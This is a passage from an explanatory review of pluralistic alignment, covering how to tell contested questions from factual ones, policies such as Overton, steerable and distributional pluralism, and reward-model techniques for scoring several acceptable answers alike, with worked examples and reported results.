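The improvement may not come only from recognising ambiguity. On AmbigQA, replacing the estimate with the human labels lowered the result from 0.513 to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimate could also reflect how difficult a question is, which would help predict errors without showing whether several answers are acceptable.

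Agreement among several models helps sort the easier prompts. In the study by Rhodes, when all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the agent's rules, where they made the same mistakes. Asking one more model to confirm the result didn't solve this. Rhodes instead had a program run the check that each rule implied, and accepted the label only if the check behaved as it should.

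If a model lists several answers to a factual question and a reference source confirms two that differ in meaning, the question has more than one acceptable answer, however the models classified it. But failing to find a second answer doesn't prove that none exists. The test also doesn't apply to poems or moral advice, because no reference source can confirm them.

A developer could therefore have models from different companies classify each prompt in two wordings, and keep the label only when all of them agree both times. With these labels, spread is easier to interpret. High spread suggests ignorance when a prompt has one answer, and low spread suggests mode collapse when it has many. None of these studies tests the whole procedure, so people should check a sample of the accepted labels. If they find nine mistakes in 300, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 6%. People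 should also review the prompts on which the models disagree, which are likely to include many of the moral and political questions.

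## Choosing what a model should do on moral and contested questions

Annotators disagree about the prompt "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and most would probably still disagree next month, although some people's moral ratings are unstable. Their disagreement doesn't determine what the model should say, so the developer has to choose whether it should describe the main views, defend one of them or decline to answer. A label that is correct under one of these policies can be an error under another.

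### Three policies for the same question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to respond to differences in values. In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people say eating meat is fine, 25% say it is wrong if the animal came from a factory farm, and 15% say it is always wrong.

Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer, usually in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The reply about meat would give all three views and the reasons for each.

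Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a perspective someone requests. If a user asks for a utilitarian's view on eating meat, the model weighs animals' suffering against the benefits people get from it.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 100 users ask whether eating meat is wrong, the model tells about 60 that it is fine and about 15 that it is always wrong.

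| Reply | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out all three views | Acceptable | Acceptable if the user wants an overview | Matches none of the survey's answers |
| Argues that eating meat is always wrong | Incomplete | Acceptable if the user asked for that view | Acceptable 15% of the time |
| Claims that cattle can't feel pain | Unacceptable, since the evidence is against it | Acceptable only as an accurate account of a view the user asked about | Acceptable as often as people say it |

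The distributional policy suits simulation, such as trying out a survey before sending it to real people. It works poorly for advice, because the answer each person gets is random. About one user in seven would be told that eating meat is always wrong, and the others might never learn that anyone thinks so.

Steering a model toward a particular perspective narrows the set of acceptable answers. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a hard moral question may have only one faithful answer within a particular ethical framework. If a user asks for the Catholic Church's position and the model replies that the Church forbids meat altogether, the reply is false, even though whether eating meat is wrong remains an open question. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and a broad label such as "conservative" can lead to a stereotyped answer.

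Ordinary post-training tends to move models away from the distributional target. Sorensen and colleagues tested several model families before and after post-training on questions from international opinion surveys, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's. This distance is zero when the two distributions match. For American respondents, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52 with Google's Gemma 7B, from 0.37 to 0.53 with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and only from 0.40 to 0.42 with GPT-3. All of these models date from early 2024 or before.

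### Copying people's mistakes

A survey is a bad target when the question has a known answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. If 30% of people say Colombia, training towards the survey penalizes a model for being more accurate than they are. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, which for this survey is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model says Mexico. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. At 0.99, when the model is almost always right, the loss is 1.39.

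The 70/30 split correctly describes what people believe, but what a model should do is a separate question. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) also separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

Overton pluralism can fail on the same question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Thirty percent is a significant share, so "Colombia" would meet the second condition and belong in the Overton window. They intend the window for questions without an established correct answer, so a developer must determine whether a question has one before collecting views on it.

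### What makes a question open

Teachers have the same problem when they decide whether to present a question as open or teach an answer. Tillson (2017) notes in *When to Teach for Belief* that a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong but not "blue is nicer than pink".

*Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) recounts how philosophers of education have tried to define a controversial issue. In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed that an issue is controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that an issue is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". He took reason to mean the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking available at the time. For example, people could legitimately disagree about what the far side of the Moon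 looked like until spacecraft photographed it.

Some philosophers use a stricter idea, faultless disagreement. In the definition Max Kölbel gave in 2004, one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. These tests give different results:

| Question | Do people disagree? | Are contrary views within reason? | Can both sides be free of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
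| Did the Holocaust happen? | Yes, because deniers exist | No | No |
| Is there life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa? | Yes | Yes | No, one side is wrong |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Yes | Yes, on most accounts | Philosophers disagree |
| Is coffee nicer than tea? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if taste sets the standard |

Bailey's test is the easiest to apply, because a developer needs only a survey. But it lets anyone who can organise dissent make a question count as open. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and under this test a model would have had to include that doubt in every answer on the subject. Bertucio describes a 2014 case in which Californian pupils of about 13 had to examine whether the Holocaust had occurred, and Bailey's test would permit that assignment. In such cases the test produces false balance, in which a baseless claim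 appears equal to a well-supported one.

Agreement can also close a question too early. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, a survey would show little to discuss.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, whose work Bertucio also describes, want teachers to prepare students for the political debates they will actually face, including those with irrational positions. A model can do this and still follow Bailey's test by explaining what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong, without treating denial as a reasonable answer.

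### Who decides what is reasonable

Dearden's test excludes Holocaust denial, but someone has to apply the test. David Archard objected that sincere and careful people can rationally discuss whether a reason is good and may never agree. Michael Hand, the test's best-known defender, replied that careful reasoners have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including the quality of moral reasons. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and torture. Even Dearden accepted that serious people may disagree about which questions are controversial. Bertucio concludes that, without a shared moral framework, the majority of educators or the loudest ones will decide, and Dearden's test then becomes the same as Bailey's.

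Hand's own use of the test shows how much its results depend on who applies it. In *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?*, he argues that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so teachers shouldn't present the question as open. Many religious believers would reject both that conclusion and his reasoning. In *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), Cooling says he doesn't want to replace the test but argues that Hand applies it too confidently. Warnick and Smith think the test is too simple for real controversies, which have many dimensions. Hand was still defending the test in *Revisited* (2026).

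Bertucio's conclusion seems too strong for factual questions. The documents and testimony refute Holocaust denial whatever the judge's moral framework. On moral questions, the objection is serious. A developer could ask reviewers with different commitments to state the best argument on each side and then check its factual premises, which would remove some bad arguments. But a racist may state no false facts and still deny that people have equal worth. If a question is open whenever some reviewers reject a premise, then whether people have equal worth is open too. The developer therefore has to assume some moral premises rather than derive them all from a neutral procedure.

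Liberal political philosophers also object that a sound argument isn't enough to justify imposing its conclusion. Tillson (2023) reports in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that Matthew Clayton and David Stevens require both a school's policy and its justification to be acceptable to all politically reasonable people. The same objection applies to a company whose model advises people of every faith. Tillson defends a graded form of the evidential approach, in which schools should encourage confidence in a claim in proportion to the available evidence. A model that took this approach wouldn't have to divide questions sharply into open and closed. It could describe one view as well supported and another as possible but weak.

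In his 2017 article, Tillson limits the test in another way. He rejects Hand's two main arguments and defends the test only where holding a false belief is harmful. On that view, a model should be firm about whether a drug harms a fetus but has less reason to correct a harmless mistake.

### If moral questions have true answers

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If eating meat is wrong, 60% of people in the imaginary survey are mistaken about it, just as 30% are mistaken about Colombia. Realists can therefore object that a developer who calls moral disagreement legitimate variation may be excusing error.

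One reply to the realist is that a question can have a right answer and still be open. There either is life under Europa's ice or there isn't, but a good textbook presents the matter as open because nobody has decisive evidence. A realist can think the same way about eating meat, believing that one side is wrong but that the arguments haven't yet shown which. A reasonable answer belongs in the acceptable set even if it later turns out to be false. Slavery is different, because a realist will regard the arguments against it as decisive, and the question is also closed under Dearden's test. So realism is mainly an objection to Bailey's test and to distributional pluralism, which would have a model defend slavery as often as the chosen population did.

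Faultless disagreement is harder to defend, even about drinks. Either coffee is nicer than tea or it isn't, so one of the two drinkers must be wrong. Relativists reply that the claim is true or false only relative to a person's taste, so both drinkers can be right. Critics doubt that the two still disagree if each is right by a different standard. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because coffee and tea are both reasonable suggestions whichever side is right. A policy that required faultlessness would also exclude every open question in science from the set of questions with several acceptable answers.

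### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

Developers publish rules that settle some of these cases in advance. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a model answering a moral question should by default give relevant context, such as laws, social norms and cultural differences, without taking a side. But if the question is clearly about violations of fundamental human rights, the model should state that they are wrong. On topics with several perspectives, the model should present each significant view in its strongest form and emphasize it in proportion to its significance and credibility.

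Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people across political divides. It says Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. The constitution explicitly rules out false balance, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

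Anthropic and OpenAI both default to something close to Overton pluralism on moral questions and allow users to request a particular perspective. Anthropic's rule depends on why people disagree, so it is closer to Dearden's test than to Bailey's. OpenAI's rule mixes the two tests, since a view can be significant because many people hold it and still have little credibility. OpenAI also fixes one moral premise, human rights. This avoids the problem of the reviewer who rejects equal worth, but people can still disagree about which rights are fundamental. Abortion is difficult because each side believes the other's policy violates a fundamental right.

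Neither document contains a procedure for borderline questions. The model has to classify them during the conversation, and Rhodes's results on legal and regulatory text suggest that different models would often classify the same question differently.

### Whose views count

A developer who decides that a question is open still has to choose whose views the model should represent. The share of people who think it wrong to eat meat differs between India and Argentina, and between young Argentines and Argentines as a whole.

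Wu and Bodhwani sorted published work by this choice. They found 70 relevant works, of which 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and a group of real people to serve as the reference. Some works had several aims or references, which gives 38 entries:

| Aim | A whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

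No work that met Wu and Bodhwani's strict criteria tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup finds reasonable. Someone may still have tried this in work that didn't meet those criteria.

Whole-population figures can hide large errors. In one example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still gets the overall average of 50% exactly right. A small overall error can also erase a minority view. If people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses.

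Steering needs a similar check. Suppose 60% of people over 70 think that eating meat is fine, and a model gives that answer 50% of the time by default. When prompted to answer as someone over 70, it gives that answer 95% of the time. The prompt moves the model's answers in the right direction but increases the error from 10 points to 35. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring whether the instruction brings the model's answers closer to the real group's. They also recommend including questions where groups barely differ, to catch a model whose answers show differences that don't exist.

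Giving every view equal space still requires the developer to choose how to divide the views. If the developer splits "eating meat is always wrong" into an argument from animal rights and an argument from the climate, opponents of meat get two places in the list instead of one, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### Training a model to present several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several views even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing near-duplicates and adding missing perspectives, they had at least five for each situation. They first trained the models to imitate 16,000 example replies, then used reinforcement learning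 on 12,000 situations. In this second stage, a model wrote several replies to each prompt, and training favoured those with above-average scores.

A reply received up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it covered, up to 0.3 for the share of its own perspectives that were distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. A small similarity model matched the reply's perspectives to the reference perspectives one to one, so one vague sentence couldn't count as covering several of them.

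The researchers tested the models on 2,000 other situations from the same data and on OP-Bench, a separate benchmark of social and political questions. In the table, coverage is the average probability, as a percentage, that a reply implies a reference perspective.

| Model | Coverage, same data | OP-Bench, all questions | OP-Bench, political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
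| Qwen3-8B after training, no such prompt | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |

Training clearly helped, and some of the gain carried over to new types of questions. But the trained model's lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 disappeared on OP-Bench, so part of that lead probably came from learning what perspectives in ValuePrism look like.

The reward for distinct perspectives was necessary. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer replies but covered no more of the references. Giving distinctness the same weight as coverage lowered coverage on situations with five references from 54.6 to 43.7.

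The scoring rule doesn't penalize unreasonable views, however. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish coverage, the share of reasonable views that a reply includes, from validity, the share of the reply's views that are reasonable. Fu and colleagues reward only coverage. Suppose the reference for the meat question contains the three views from the survey, and a reply presents all three. If the reply adds a fourth view, that cattle are machines without feelings, validity falls to 75%, but the score doesn't change because coverage is still three out of three and all four views are distinct. A developer could subtract points for every view that matches no reference, but this would also penalize reasonable views missing from the reference list. Such omissions are likely because a language model wrote the list, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean towards majority values.

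The score also doesn't measure how much support each view has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models counter false balance by stating the support or certainty behind each answer, though they noted in 2024 that models were poor at this.

### Training a model to match a survey

To preserve the spread of opinion instead, a developer can keep a set of reward functions, as the next section explains, or train the policy directly on survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, directly on survey results from two datasets. One had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys. The other came from the game show Family Feud, where contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers.

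On the Pew questions, Jo measured how much probability would have to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to match the public's answers. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model only reduced the average to 0.17, since temperature can't correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order. Training on one topic nearly always helped with others, and it helped most when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about politics improved answers about trust in institutions.

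Free-form answers were harder. On new Family Feud questions, the model misplaced an average of about 67% of its probability, down from about 74%, and on a fifth of them it still produced none of the answers people gave.

The training also changed abilities unrelated to surveys. After learning from the Pew questions, the model scored lower on most of the general-knowledge topics Jo reports. After Family Feud, it scored higher on general knowledge but lost much of its ability to write. It left about one in three short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines, probably because the training answers were only a few words long. These results come from a single model of this size and may not carry over to larger ones. Still, they give developers who need simulated survey answers a reason to train a separate model for that purpose instead of changing the assistant.

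## Training reward models that keep acceptable answers level

Most prompts have no survey to match, so developers usually rely on a reward model instead. When a prompt has several good answers, the model should give them similar scores, all well above those of unacceptable answers.

The penalty weight β determines how small the score gaps between acceptable answers should be, and how large the gaps between right and wrong answers should be. In the formula for the best policy, a score gap of $g$ between two answers multiplies their starting odds by $e^{g/\beta}$. At a weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.07 between two acceptable answers doubles the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 0.69 between a right and a wrong answer multiplies the odds in favor of the right one by about a thousand. The second gap is about ten times the first at any weight.

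### The Ties test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a direct test of these gaps. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones.

Ties combines two checks in a weighted score. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

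$$\min_{\text{correct}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r \;>\; \max_{\text{correct}} r - \min_{\text{correct}} r$$

Here are three imaginary reward models that score five answers to "Name one Spanish-speaking country".

| | Level scores | One favourite | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Peru | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spain | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Brazil (wrong) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
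| Portugal (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest correct minus highest wrong | 2.1 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Highest correct minus lowest correct | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| First check | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Second check | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The scores in the middle column would pass an ordinary accuracy test, because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But training on those scores would favour Mexico over Spain far more strongly than Spain over Brazil.

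Passing both checks doesn't guarantee a varied policy. If the policy starts with equal odds, training on the level scores with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes it favour Mexico over Spain by 55 to 1. A weight of 1 reduces this to 1.5 to 1, but the policy then favours Spain over Brazil by only 8 to 1. The test only requires the margin to be larger than the spread, while meeting the targets of 2 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 requires a margin ten times as large as the spread.

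### How well reward models do

These are some of Malik and colleagues' results, all for models from 2025 or earlier. "Average" covers all six parts of the benchmark.

| Model | Average | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B (judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Their own reward model, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
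| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average scores almost ten points below the top model on Ties. But Ties has only 102 prompts, so a score near 85 is uncertain by around seven points either way, and the order of the top few models means little.

The researchers' own reward models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, so a model that gives each answer a single score can do well on this test. Results depended heavily on the training data. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both. A model based on Tulu 3 8B gained much less from the combination, scoring 56.1 and 57.5 after training on the single datasets and 60.6 after training on both. Longer training also hurt at the highest learning rate they tried, where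 the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three. The average over all parts fell too, but by less.

Comparable results from 2026 are scarce. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports Ties scores of 5.5 and 6.1 for conventionally trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 20.9 for a larger one. None of the alternative training methods scored above 12.5 at the two smaller sizes. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) leave Ties out because it doesn't fit their scoring methods. The second paper counts any tie for first place as a failure, which makes sense when exactly one answer is right but would penalize a judge for rating Mexico and Peru equally.

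*VERA* (October 2026) includes the Ties prompts, but its judges select answers instead of scoring them, and it warns that the results aren't comparable with the published ones. A judge that only selects can choose Mexico every time without showing how much lower it would score Peru. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that explicit rubrics raised a Qwen3-32B judge from 56.86% to 82.35% on Ties. Those percentages match 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, so that study may also have used a simple pass or fail. It credits the rubrics with helping the judge to be decisive in ambiguous cases, but the original test penalizes a judge for being decisive between two correct answers.

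It's also unclear how much a good Ties score helps when a reward model is put to use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks, and Ties scores predicted the results less well than the overall average of the benchmark that includes Ties. They point out that none of the seven benchmarks tests the skill Ties measures. They also trained policies with 17 reward models, but measured the policies' task performance, not the variety of their answers.

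### Ties and margins in the training loss

The simplest way to bring two scores together is to train on pairs that people have called ties. Bradley–Terry has no place for a tie, but older extensions of it do. In Davidson's version, with a score gap of $d = r_A - r_B$,

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are overall. The probability is highest when the gap is zero, so every labelled tie pulls the two scores together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built this and a similar rule by Rao and Kupper into DPO. In translation and summarization, they could then add tied pairs to the training data without the loss of performance that the same pairs caused in ordinary DPO. A tie between two wrong answers pulls their scores together as well, so the method still needs other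 pairs to push both of them down.

When the data has no ties, a developer can estimate how contested each pair is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had the language model Llama-3 70B vote ten times on every training pair and turned the votes into a margin. If $k$ of $n$ votes go to A, then

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

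where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a gap into a probability. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The winner needs a bigger lead when the simulated voters agree.

The researchers tested this on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how many of ten users would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. This is the desired pattern, but a gain of 0.054 on 106 pairs could well be chance, and the estimates are guesses about users rather than counts of their votes.

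The formula also has two weaknesses. First, the margin never narrows a gap. If human labels split 70/30 and the margin is 0.4, the gap with the lowest loss is 1.04, compared with 0.85 under plain Bradley–Terry. Contested answers end up closer together only relative to uncontested ones. Second, the margin ignores which answer the simulated voters chose. If an annotator marks "Colombia" as the largest Spanish-speaking country and the simulated voters choose Mexico 10–0, the margin is 1. Training then pushes Colombia's score even further above Mexico's, when the conflict should have prompted someone to check the label.

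### Predicting how far opinions spread

Another approach is to have the reward model predict how much people's opinions of an answer vary. Zhang and colleagues, who showed that ordinary score gaps can't pick out contested pairs, replaced each score with a normal distribution that has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The difference between two answers is then also normally distributed:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\right)$$

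The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They count a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of votes for that label, and training on all the individual votes fits these predictions to the actual shares.

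For example, suppose A's mean is 0.6 above B's. The predicted labels depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Standard deviation | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 54% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 15% |

People mildly agree in the first row, while nearly a third prefer B in the second. To flag contested pairs, the researchers calculate $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(s_A + s_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other examples. A low value means the spread is large compared with the difference between the means.

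HelpSteer2 also has a rating from 1 to 5 for each answer. For that dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the share of annotators who would give each rating. An answer counts as divisive if the classifier predicts both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
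| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Older mean-and-variance model | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy measures how often the model agrees with an annotator about the better answer, and AUROC measures how well it detects contested pairs. The older model doesn't account for ties or preference strength, and its accuracy is much lower. The new model detects contested pairs better than Bradley–Terry without losing accuracy. The rating classifier detects them best, but with slightly lower accuracy.

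The detection is still weak. If the measure has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for both kinds of pair, a threshold that catches half the contested pairs also flags about 34% of the others at an AUROC of 0.615, and about 30% at 0.648. With around 500 test pairs per dataset, the AUROCs are uncertain by at least 0.05 either way. The measure is good enough for deciding which pairs should get more votes, but not for deleting or reweighting pairs automatically.

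A wide spread doesn't show why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs or handling them separately in training. This would avoid penalizing tea as an answer to a request for a drink suggestion, but it could also remove the pair that teaches the model not to say Colombia when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country.

### When opinions have two peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it is a poor fit for ratings from a divided audience. Suppose half of annotators rate a blunt answer about eating meat 5 and half rate it 1. The best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 3, even though nobody gave that rating.

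Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Diffusion Reward Models* by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They add random noise to known scores and train a small network to predict the noise, given a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the predicted scores had more peaks where people disagreed more.

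How a developer uses these scores matters as much as their shape. Averaging them into a single number removes the peaks. Wang and colleagues also try scoring each answer near the low end of its range, which improves some choices between answers. This could be harmful on open questions, because it favours a bland answer that everyone finds passable over one that many people love and some dislike.

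More peaks in an answer's scores don't identify it as an error either. One version of the model learns only from winners and losers, with fixed target scores of 0.5 for winners and −0.5 for losers. If "Colombia" wins some comparisons and loses others across similar prompts, its scores can develop two peaks, as tea's can.

### A set of reward functions that splits like the annotators

Instead of giving one model a spread of scores, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward functions, each of which leads to its own policy. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers,

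$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathbf{1}[r_k(A) > r_k(B)] = \text{share of annotators who prefer } A$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reward function $k$. With ten equally weighted functions and a 70/30 vote, seven score coffee above tea and three score tea above coffee.

A single reward model can be perfectly calibrated but far from level, because sharpening at a penalty weight of 0.1 turns a correct 70% into odds of 4,800 to 1. With ten separate policies, sharpening makes each one more consistent, but three still suggest tea, so a developer who assigns users to policies at random gets roughly the original 70/30 split.

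The method learns from the proportions of votes and doesn't require voters' identities or groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models without outliers can represent varied preferences accurately, and their practical training method improved calibration in experiments.

Matching the split on every pair doesn't determine how people rank all the answers. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second, but a pairwise calibrated set could represent either one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a model can be calibrated on parts of a ranking without being calibrated on whole rankings.

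Calibration in the usual sense is weaker still, because it averages over prompts. It requires only that events predicted at 70% happen 70% of the time. A reward model could meet this condition by predicting a 70% preference for A on every pair, even if everyone prefers A on half the pairs and only 40% do on the other half. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by requiring the prediction to match people's preferences on each pair, but measuring that takes several votes per pair. Thies and colleagues found that reward models' calibration is closely but not perfectly correlated with their benchmark accuracy, so a developer who chooses by accuracy alone may miss some differences in calibration.

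### Attaching a value to each vote

A set of reward functions reproduces a split without explaining it. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, partly explain such splits by grouping annotations according to the values behind them. They form the groups by clustering the reasons annotators wrote, using an expert list of values, or using traits such as age and ethnicity as a proxy for values. The first two methods group judgments rather than people, so the same annotator's judgments can fall under compassion on one prompt and personal freedom on another.

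For preference data, the reward model receives the value group $S$ along with each answer, and each group has its own temperature $u_S$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid S) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A, S) - r(B, S)}{u_S}\right)$$

The scores can rank answers differently for different values, and the temperature controls how confident the prediction is. A score gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance of being preferred at a temperature of 1, but only 60% at a temperature of 2. If a vote reflects several values, the model averages their temperatures.

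The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 169,000 preference pairs, with existing labels for the values involved. They checked calibration within each group by plotting actual preference rates against predicted ones. The ideal slope is 1.

| Method | Accuracy | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no values | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| Separate output for each value group | 0.63 | 0.96 |
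| Value-group calibration | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Calibration improved clearly, and accuracy improved a little. The comparison with the first row isn't quite fair, because the other methods were given the values behind the vote they were predicting. Compared with the method with separate outputs, which had the same information, the gain in accuracy was only 0.01. In practice, someone also has to supply the value group, for example by asking users what matters to them. Parappan and Henao found that calibration carried over from one way of grouping to another for well-represented values, but not for rare ones.

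Value groups come closer than the other methods to showing why people disagree. On the pet discipline question, animal welfare and the user's freedom to decide might explain most of the split. On the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country, people who say Mexico and people who say Colombia are both trying to be accurate, so they belong in the same group, and the 70/30 split remains inside it. A developer could treat a split that persists within a value group as a reason to check the facts, though it would only be a hint, since two people with the same values can still prefer different drinks. Training doesn't use this hint. The model learns to predict 70/30 within the group, and its slope is best when it does.

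### The same 70/30 on a fact

All of these methods fit people's votes in some form, so none can detect from the votes alone that a 30% minority is wrong. Better calibration doesn't help, and it can lead a developer to choose the worse reward model.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts about taste and 100 about facts. Annotators split 70/30 on every prompt, and the majority is right on the factual ones.

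| Reward model | Prediction on taste | Prediction on facts | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the votes | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Knows the facts | 70% | 99% | 14.5 points |

The first model is perfectly calibrated to the annotators. The second is just as good on taste and much better on facts, but it scores worse on calibration. Training towards the votes would also penalize the second model, as training towards a survey does. If the 70% were wrong, the first model would favour the false answer.

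Calibration to the votes therefore needs a second source of information that shows which prompts it should apply to. This could be a label for the kind of prompt or, better, a verifier that checks each answer. With a verifier, a developer can build the target from the start of this section directly into the reward:

$$R(x, y) = M\,v(x, y) + t(x, y), \qquad 0 \le t(x, y) \le c$$

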